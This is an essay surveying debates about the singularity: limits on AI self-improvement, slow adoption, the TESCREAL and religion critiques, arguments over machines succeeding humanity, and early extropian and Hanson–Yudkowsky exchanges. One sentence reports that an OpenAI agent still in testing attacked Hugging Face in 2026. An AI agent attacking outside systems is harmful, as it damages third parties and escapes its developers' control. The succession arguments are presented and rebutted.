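Bottlenecks can also shrink. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred. If AI planned the experiments so well that the researchers waited only 5 weeks instead of 10, the project would be twenty times as fast as it was without AI. Companies have good reason to work on whatever is slowing them down. But the remaining work can grow. Programmers who receive ten times as much code from AI may need more time to check it than they used to.

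Recent evidence from the AI company Anthropic partly supports both sides. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code it was adding to its software. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". AI therefore appears to be speeding up AI research, but by much less than the share of code might suggest. If writing code were the whole job and Claude did 80% of it instantly, research would be five times as fast. This comparison is rough, because 80% of the code may not take 80% of the time to write, but it suggests that other work is holding researchers back.

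Salvaggio also gives reasons for caution about the estimate. Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the published version, and was about to sell shares to the public.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position between the two camps in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI is making much of AI research easier, and in March he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he calls the process "lossy" and doesn't think it will lead to a sudden takeoff.

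### Adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could improve quickly and still change society slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology, by which they don't mean a minor one. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, electricity and the internet are normal too. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the four steps a new technology goes through. For medical AI they might look like this:

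1. Invention: researchers find a better way to train a model.
2. Innovation: a company uses the model to build a program that reads X-rays.
3. Adoption: some doctors start using the program.
4. Diffusion: hospitals reorganise their work around it, and governments change the rules on who may sign a diagnosis.

The last step can take decades. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. According to an IMF article (2025), steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to make much difference, and factory owners had to bring workers together in new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

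Even fast adoption may achieve little if people use AI mainly to compete with each other. Suppose the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write ten times as many pages. Each side has to keep up with the other, but the judge doesn't reach a fairer decision and has far more to read.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common view that AI is already spreading at record speed. Many people hold that view because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying a product is different from changing how you work. They point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used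 them on any given day.

The last example also shows that a low rate of use need not last long. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the thinking model automatically, and use of that model rose sharply. Users had needed a better product rather than decades to adapt. This doesn't refute the argument, because hospitals and courts are harder to change than a menu in an app.

A more serious reply is that an AI company doesn't need to wait for hospitals or courts. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence emerges inside a company's laboratory, largely cut off from the rest of the economy. As soon as a new model works, researchers there can use it to build the next one. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues class generative AI as an invention that helps people make other inventions, as the microscope did. They still expect its effect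 on productivity to depend on how fast businesses can absorb it, a process that has historically been slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are external to the AI itself, so a better design can't remove them. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

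They also claim that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to control them. This is too optimistic. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 was still being tested, so the attack did not depend on any customer adopting it.

### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast or how far it will go. Singularitarians make claims about both, and a sceptic can accept one set of claims without the other.

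| Subject | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI will do more and more of the work of building AI | Within a few years this will make progress dramatically faster |
| Superintelligence | AI will outdo people at more and more tasks | It will soon far exceed the best people at virtually everything |
| Effects on society | AI will change how people live and work | A century of technological progress may fit into a decade |

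Recent progress has made it very hard to doubt the direction of change. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems. METR measures how long skilled people need for the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three or four months since 2024. Several sceptics had predicted that progress would stall well before this.

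In 2017 Chollet could fairly describe AI systems as specialised in "extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go, but that description doesn't fit today's models, even though their abilities are uneven. His argument about bottlenecks has held up much better, as have Pinker's about experiments and Narayanan and Kapoor's about adoption, because they concern speed and scale, which don't depend only on what a model can do. For example, a drug trial would take just as long even if a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

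Williams leans towards the sceptics on speed and scale, partly because extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in history needs very good evidence. This is a sensible starting point, although it would also have led people in 1750 to dismiss a prediction of the Industrial Revolution. Williams doesn't consider any of the sceptical arguments decisive. He thinks sceptics have to allow that the singularitarians may be right, and that governments and voters should give that possibility a lot of weight.

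### An accelerationist who doubts the explosion

Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate people's jobs, and now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), he put the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%. This would mean AI improving its own software so much that ten years of progress might take six months, without more chips or new data from the outside world. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance at more than 50%.

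Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. He was once more doubtful about the timing. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he had expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy. For 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, Erdil predicts only AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

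Erdil's view makes it easier to favour acceleration. If AI improves gradually, people will have time to notice problems and fix them, and a pause would delay the benefits without preventing a sudden disaster. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a serious plan even if the chance of an explosion is only 20%, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later.

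Even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could have good reason to support a short pause. Suppose an explosion has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 25% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is then 5%. According to the figures given earlier, a ten-year delay would have to remove nearly three quarters of that risk for people now alive to break even, while a one-year delay would have to remove only about 7% of it.

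## The charges of religion, ideology and a wish to replace humanity

Ideology critics ask why people believe in a singularity, who gains from the belief, and whether the believers want a future with humans in it. They care less about how fast AI will change the world.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

Some Christians expect a Rapture, in which God will lift believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod used the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division* (1998), and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross turned the joke into the title of a 2012 novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Critics who mean the comparison seriously point to parallels like these:

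| In religion | In singularitarian writing |
|---|---|
| An all-knowing God | A superintelligence |
| The end of the present age | A point beyond which the old rules stop working |
| Heaven and hell | Abundance for everyone, or extinction |
| Resurrection and eternal life | Copying minds into computers, and an end to ageing |
| Prophets who name a date | Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 |
| A duty to prepare | Working to bring superintelligence about or to make it safe |

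A few people have taken the idea literally. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to AI. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021 and gave its last $172,000 to a civil-rights fund, but announced a revival in 2023 and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Elon Musk also expects some people to worship a superintelligence. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of a December interview, he retells an old joke in which scientists ask each new AI whether God exists, until one replies that there is now a God.

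None of these parallels makes the forecast false. If astronomers announced that a comet would hit Earth in 2045, they too would be a small group predicting doomsday on a particular date, and testing their claim would still require checking the comet's orbit. Critics also choose which features to compare. Someone could describe climate science in terms of sin, judgement and repentance, but carbon dioxide would still warm the planet. Some singularitarian forecasts also lack the most comforting part of the Rapture, which is that believers are saved. In the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the people who believed their warning would die along with everyone else.

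The comparison works better as a warning about motives. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his dead father's papers in the hope that AI can one day recreate him. People who badly want something tend to examine the arguments for it less carefully, and a comforting story can spread whether or not it is true. The number of people who believe in a singularity is therefore weak evidence that one is coming. The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes a restrained version of this point in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He writes that the excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) makes him suspicious, partly because definitions of AGI range from a system that does economically useful work to a new form of life.

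Wishes can distort critics' judgement too, since someone who hates the thought of machines outdoing people has a motive to dismiss evidence that it could happen. Accelerationists also accuse safety advocates of religious thinking. The founders of Mechanize, for example, compared arguments about AI risk to theology.

### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres tell a more specific story about where these beliefs came from. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that the people promoting AI and the people warning of doom share a common origin in the seven TESCREAL movements. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace those movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The family tree runs roughly as follows:

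1. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, for the hope that humanity could rise above its present nature. Huxley was also a eugenicist. Seen & Unseen quotes his warning to a 1962 symposium that "Our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", by which he meant that its hereditary quality was falling.
2. From the late 1980s the extropians built a movement around transhumanism and hoped to create posthuman minds and settle space. Modern cosmists wanted much the same. Singularitarians expected superintelligence to make it possible.
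3. Yudkowsky, who was a singularitarian, founded the rationalist community, whose members try to reason and make decisions better.
4. Effective altruism grew up beside it from about 2009. Some effective altruists became longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that "many of the very same discriminatory attitudes" that drove eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. It also argues that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Torres's evidence includes a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old student, and apologised for in 2023.

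An idea's ancestry proves little by itself. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem effective accelerationists like to cite, was an active eugenicist, and doctors now use his statistical methods to test vaccines. The policies also differ. California sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials had labelled "feeble minded", whereas transhumanists mostly want adults to choose enhancements for themselves. Critics can answer that private choices add up. If most parents selected embryos for high test scores, schools might spend less on children who score badly. In the review essay *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) discusses a book that extends the eugenics charge to AI, and asks about the assumption that being less intelligent than a machine makes people inferior to it.

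The claim about present attitudes matters most, and a survey could test it. An email one student once wrote is far too little evidence of what thousands of engineers think today.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against the critics, tracing their talk of "millenarianism" to Christian debates in the early and mid-twentieth century. The critics may still be correct even if this history is accurate.

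### Does the acronym lump opponents together?

*Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) is a reply to the thesis by James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. Both want a left-wing politics that welcomes new technology. They objected that the acronym groups philosophies that contradict each other and that the thesis, like a conspiracy theory, attributes many separate events to one hidden ideology. They were still contesting it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

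A critic can't assume that an effective altruist holds the other six beliefs. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in posthuman minds. Globaia, which publishes simplified definitions from the 2024 paper, cautions that not everyone in these movements holds every view, and that the paper is about the ideas driving the race to AGI.

The shared background is real, however. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, rejects most of the thesis but accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing but share assumptions about elections that would have to be explained to a medieval peasant. Andreessen described himself on Twitter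 as a "TESCREAList".

The comparison with conspiracy theories is only partly fair. Conspiracy theorists usually claim that people are plotting in secret, while most of the links that Gebru and Torres describe are in books, blogs and public records. But their thesis resembles a conspiracy theory when no evidence could count against it. If someone who wants AI faster and someone who wants to ban it both count as evidence of the same ideology, a critic of that ideology needs to say what a person outside it would do differently.

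Brennan also defends the movement against the charge that it would sacrifice living people for imaginary future ones. Longtermists worry about AI more than climate change, Brennan writes, because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction, and "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is an overstatement, since counting future generations made a ten-year delay much easier to justify in the earlier calculation. Two people who agree about every fact could still disagree about that delay because of their philosophy.

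### Salvation, inevitability and power

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises much the same ideas in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He calls them "the ideology of technological salvation". Much of his case concerns physics and biology, and doesn't depend on the motives of the people who hold these ideas. For instance, he thinks a self-sustaining city on Mars is "effectively impossible" because the planet has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and poisonous soil, though engineers could prove him wrong by solving those problems.

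In Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, Becker also says that AI overlords and posthuman utopias are "distractions from the present." They can distract, for example when a minister spends a meeting on robot uprisings and never gets to biased software in the benefits office. But some precautions deal with both problems. An inspector with access to a company's model can test it for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* lists Andreessen and Yudkowsky among Becker's targets, so his book raises the same question about lumping opponents together.

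James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, objects to claims about superintelligence because of who benefits from them. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published by Noema in December 2025, criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. The criticism applies to company heads who make the familiar argument that a rival will build the dangerous machine anyway, so their own careful firm had better build it first. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they wouldn't propose a treaty if they thought superintelligence inevitable.

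Nathalie Maréchal argued in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026) that a "cult of AI" has gained real power. Maréchal points out that SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, relied on the prospect of superintelligence in its pitch to investors and had a market value of more than $2 trillion. Maréchal thinks polite society ignored such beliefs because they sounded too odd to matter, and accuses the believers of wanting to automate away human work and independence and replace democracy with rule by the rich.

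The amount of money is a good reason to examine what these companies' owners believe, but it doesn't show that their investors belong to a cult. Someone can buy SpaceX shares because the company launches satellites. Maréchal also describes superintelligence as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", which is much more than most forecasters predict. Good's machine only had to beat people at intellectual work, which it could do without feeling anything or knowing everything.

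### Four claims about succession

Maréchal writes that believers hope for posthumans who will be a "worthy successor" to humankind. The accusation that some technologists want machines to replace people is the gravest of the three charges, and people who make it or deny it often run four different claims together:

| Claim | What it says about succession | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Machines could one day take humanity's place | Good's warning in 1959 that the explosion might end in extermination |
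| Likely | They probably will, unless people prevent it | Yudkowsky and Soares on any superintelligence built soon |
| Acceptable | It would be no great loss, if the machines were good enough | Someone who cares whether minds flourish but not which kind |
| Desirable | People should welcome it or help it along | Moravec's advice to "bow out" |

People can call succession likely without wanting it, just as a doctor can say that a patient will probably die without wanting the patient to die. The people who predict succession may be the ones trying hardest to stop it.

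Hans Moravec was an early advocate of machines replacing humanity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". A decade later, in *Robot*, he called such machines "ourselves in more potent form" and thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He had in mind something closer to retirement than to mass killing.

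Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody runs the world or speaks for all of humanity. He also said that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. From this he concluded that AI, or people who have enhanced themselves with it, will succeed humans as they are today.

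His reasons support the claim that succession is likely, but they don't show that anyone should welcome it. People might also change the fact he gives as his first reason. Plan A and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose are both attempts to get governments to act together on this question.

Verdon and Bayeslord's statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" comes closest to calling succession acceptable. Taken alone, it means only that a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of cells. In the same text, they add that some in the movement, Verdon included, consider themselves post-humanists and think intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars, but neither this nor the first statement requires anyone on Earth to disappear.

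People who distrust e/acc may be reacting to its cheerful tone rather than to a wish to replace humanity. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke sides with the accelerationists but expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if it ends disease and poverty. He thinks accelerationists must know this, and that they sound callous because they are cheerful about it. A reader replied that Nick Land, who inspired the movement, is "explicitly anti-human". Clarke's explanation requires less guesswork about motives, because someone can accept terrible harm for the sake of benefits to other people without wanting humanity replaced.

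### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts. Musk has used it as a metaphor for humanity since August 3, 2014, when, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he first posted on the subject. He wrote that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it was "increasingly probable" that they were, according to the full post reproduced by Quotewise.

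On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the responses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, found the post terrifying and said that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that a mask had come off. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, understood Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but still stressed the danger of AI.

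Musk's tone did change, because he now called it a success for humanity to serve as a bootloader, a role he had once hoped was not its only one. But he didn't mention in the post what happens to the bootloader afterwards. A computer keeps its bootloader after it starts and needs it again to restart after a crash.

Musk likewise said in the December interview that he didn't think humans should disappear. He argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, so people should stay as a last safeguard. His favourite future comes from the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which powerful AIs look after humans and help them thrive. He also described falling out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. By Musk's account, he told Page that humans must survive alongside machine minds, and Page called him a "speciesist".

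Together, these remarks suggest that Musk wants superintelligence to spread and humans to survive. Marcus's reading goes beyond what the post says, but critics can object without it. In an October interview that 虎嗅网 also translated, Musk doubted that people could keep final control over machines a million times more intelligent than they are, and compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, an endangered species, in a nature reserve. Someone can reasonably refuse to live at the mercy of a machine, even if it is kind, as its builder hopes.

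### The case for letting machines inherit the future

The best argument for succession doesn't require any hatred of people. It runs like this:

1. What makes human life valuable is what minds can do and feel, such as love, curiosity and joy. The chemistry of the brain matters only because it makes these possible.
2. Machines could have minds like that, perhaps with deeper understanding and more happiness than people can manage.
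3. Every generation already gives way to another. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them, and evolution would change humanity beyond recognition in a few million years anyway.
4. Machines could survive in places that would kill people. Becker's objections to living on Mars hardly apply to a being that doesn't breathe.

On this view, a civilisation of happy, curious machines would be humanity's greatest achievement, and mourning its lack of human bodies would be like mourning that one's grandchildren have a different surname. Centauri Dreams (2025), a site about interstellar travel, imagines autonomous starships carrying machine "descendants" to other suns. It suggests that people resist the idea partly because it gives them no one to identify with, whereas readers of a novel see the world through human eyes.

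The second step is the weakest. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a machine trained on human writing could describe joy convincingly without feeling any. Succession could therefore replace billions of people with machines that feel nothing, a future Bostrom has compared to a Disneyland without children. Machines could also be conscious and still care about nothing that people would recognise as good.

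Uncertainty about whether machines can be conscious is a strong reason to wait before replacing humans with them. If a civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand of them on finding out would take only a millionth of its time. Replacing humans before the answer is known could leave a civilisation with no one in it who feels anything.

The comparison with children also fails because children don't usually need their parents to vanish, and a child who killed or imprisoned them would not be carrying on the family's traditions. Billions of living people have plans, and a future machine's happiness doesn't compensate them for losing those plans. A peaceful succession, in which people chose to have no more children, would avoid the killing, but that choice would have to be free, which is hard to guarantee if the machines control the jobs, the news and the police.

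Even if all four steps were sound, they would support creating machine minds but not ending humanity. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so machines could leave the Solar System to humans and still have more than 99.999999% of them. A supporter of succession therefore has to explain why machines should replace humanity rather than settle elsewhere.

Page's charge of speciesism is harder to dismiss. If machines could suffer, it would be cruel to ignore their pain just because they weren't human. But people can take that pain seriously and still want humanity to survive, much as a parent can care about other people's children without agreeing to trade their own for cleverer ones.

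### Are safety advocates also on the machines' side?

Torres makes the same accusation against people who want to slow AI down. In the October article, Torres calls Scott Alexander a "pro-extinctionist" along the same lines as Yudkowsky. Torres's evidence is a passage from Alexander's open letter to Pinker, where Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres concludes that Alexander would find any future without superintelligence unacceptable, and that the AI he hopes for would turn willing people into digital beings who fill the cosmos.

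Torres's own wording counts against the charge. If the AI transforms only people who want to change, everyone else can stay human, and nothing in that plan makes humanity extinct. Alexander's letter does show that he thinks superintelligence is desirable in the long run, but someone can think that and also believe that humans should survive it. Human survival is the whole purpose of the alignment research that Plan A would fund.

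Torres has better evidence that safety advocates helped start the race they now deplore. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres writes that Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Two future founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind spoke there in 2010, and Thiel later invested $1.85 million in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and considers AI the biggest risk of the century, also invested in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months and announced a new AI company four months later.

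Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says the only way to avoid drowning is to make him captain. The record is embarrassing, and it gives governments a reason to seek advice from people with no stake in these companies. But it fits a simpler explanation than a wish for extinction. People who expect somebody to build a dangerous machine may decide to build it first and more carefully, though they may be badly mistaken about what that will achieve.

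Will Solfiac, another critic whom Torres quotes, made a narrower objection to Alexander's letter, that it expressed a preference for "human disempowerment (via AI utopia)". This is a real difficulty with Plan A. Humans would survive its last stage, but they might no longer be able to change their minds once superintelligent AI was guarding the peace.

Torres says that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose letting machines take over, and asks whether trying to make them accept it could start a war. The claim about public opinion is rhetoric and doesn't come from a survey, but neither the question about war nor Häggström's demand that most people consent first depends on it. Supporters of Plan A would have to explain how they would ask for consent and what they would do if people refused.

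## Online arguments about the singularity before 2022

Some people who now want to stop AI and some who want to speed it up used to argue on the email list of the extropians, a transhumanist group. *Extropianism*, a page on a personal website, describes their movement as a response to "doomsayers", such as those who thought a growing population would run out of food. The extropians generally welcomed new technology, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would change the world and whether anyone could predict what would follow.

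### The 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea

Robin Hanson, an economist on the extropians' list, thought that discussions of the singularity were too unfocused to test the idea. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen did, that Vinge answered them, and that an open debate followed on the list for two weeks in September.

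Hanson doubted that smarter minds would create even smarter ones at an accelerating pace, because people make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not accelerated, and engineers with far better computers had not sped up Moore's law. Max More, the philosopher who wrote the extropians' principles, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case 27 years later.

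Several contributors also rejected Vinge's claim that the world after a singularity is unknowable. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already know a good deal about how different minds might work. He complained that Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to think further ahead, and asked Vinge to rebuke them. Nick Bostrom, then a student, argued that if nobody could know anything about life after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to aim for a good one.

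Bostrom thought a superintelligence would normally have the values its makers gave it. He thought a machine whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches was plausible, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a machine the wrong values. Safety advocates and their opponents still disagree about whether such a mistake would be a rare accident or the usual result of training.

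Vinge still suspected that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but he conceded that a more "level-headed view" seemed increasingly plausible. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", software would improve only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Raising hardware power from a million units to a trillion would make software only twice as effective, because the logarithm would go from 6 to 12.

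Vinge suggested watching how people built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept using conventional engineering, but thought a singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Today's AI systems, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, look much more like the methods he associated with a singularity.

By the end of the symposium, Vinge had reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible fairly soon and that progress would then be harder to understand than before. Frustrated, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge's concept meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast.

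Hanson had confined the argument to Vinge's concept of the singularity so that the term wouldn't become "all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected in an email headed *Singularity* that Vinge had merely noticed the singularity, and that the question was about "Earth's Singularity". A week later, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity* why he could find no coherent published analysis if so many technologists agreed. Yudkowsky was right that an event doesn't depend on what its best-known forecaster says about it, but a forecast can be tested only if it stays the same during the argument.

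### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky, still a teenager, told the symposium that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". If machines and people came into conflict, he would side with the machines. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with all this, but he warned that many successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. He added that such claims are sometimes true.

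A year earlier, Yudkowsky had worked out an argument that building a superintelligence must be right, whatever the truth about morality. He took it apart in a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It went roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, so building a superintelligence does no harm.
3. If it does, people have failed to agree on what the meaning is, but a superintelligence could find out.
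4. So people should build one.

The argument works only if the superintelligence also acts on what it finds. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky believed at the time that any superintelligence would automatically do what was "right". But a burglar can know that stealing is wrong and still steal. If a machine could likewise understand morality without caring about it, following the argument would mean building something that might kill everyone.

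Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". His reasons closely resemble those accelerationists gave more than twenty years later.

| Argument | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Later accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | 150,000 people die every day, and waiting condemns many of the living to die of old age | Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |
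| Nobody can stop it | Sooner or later someone will build a superintelligence, whatever the safeguards | Verdon says people don't have the power to stop progress |
| Bans help the wrong people | Rogue states or terrorists would develop the technology in secret | Andreessen fears that China will dominate AI |
| Standing still is dangerous too | A war fought with nanotechnology could come first | Verdon warns of an asteroid that a stagnant civilisation couldn't deflect |

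He went further than most of them when he wrote that people might still share the goal of creating a superintelligence even if it were certain to exterminate humanity, because dying that way seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

Yudkowsky also tried to bring about the singularity. On the first day of 2000, he proposed reaching it through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010, in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). That year he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says it originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI, 2024).

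Yudkowsky came to take the danger of AI seriously in stages. By 2001 he was writing about how to design a benevolent AI, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, but he still didn't seriously believe that the project could fail. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compares himself at that stage to a teenager who admits that a crash is possible but doesn't wear a seat belt because the possibility doesn't feel real. In late 2002 he realised that his 1997 plans, as far as they made sense at all, would have been fatal. He decided that nobody should try something unfamiliar without first knowing that it hid no disaster. The institute turned to safety research around 2003. By 2024 it wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024).

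In a comment on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised an objection that AI companies still make. He argued that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on finishing the safety work first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. He also thought that people who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in building AI sooner without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome.

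Someone who accepts both points has a reason to want rules that bind every laboratory, which is roughly where MIRI ended up.

Critics have used Yudkowsky's early views against him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of an impression that "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" had guided each stage of his career, though the critic was not sure they could defend such a broad claim. Yudkowsky was certain and wrong in 1997, which is a reason to discount his confidence now. But readers can check his stated reason for changing his mind without trusting him, because it depends only on whether intelligence guarantees kindness.

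Yudkowsky's reversal also shows how much accelerationists and safety advocates have in common. He still believed that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than almost anything else, but he no longer believed that it would be good by nature. Without that belief, every argument for speed in the table needs an estimate of the risk. More did not follow him. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 debate, reports that Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence that nobody understands to kill everyone, while More warned that too much caution could also endanger humanity.

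### One sudden takeoff or many gradual advances?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question of how fast an intelligence explosion would be, in a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a "foom" likely. In the typical version, as Byrnes describes it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. Hanson expected many organisations to improve AI together and stay roughly level.

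Yudkowsky's evidence included the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same design, and humans evolved from the common ancestor in only a few million years, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He argued that a modest improvement in an AI's design might therefore bring an enormous gain in ability, and that an AI that could rewrite its own program might make many such improvements in a row.

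Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which no small team could produce alone. Companies buy tools from each other, hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas, so one company's discovery soon helps the rest. No single farm or factory had taken over the world when farming and industry transformed the economy. But he didn't expect the change to be slow. In an article for IEEE Spectrum that year, he noted that farming had made the human economy grow up to 250 times faster, and industry about 60 times faster again. After another jump of that size, an economy that now doubles every fifteen years would double every few weeks or months.

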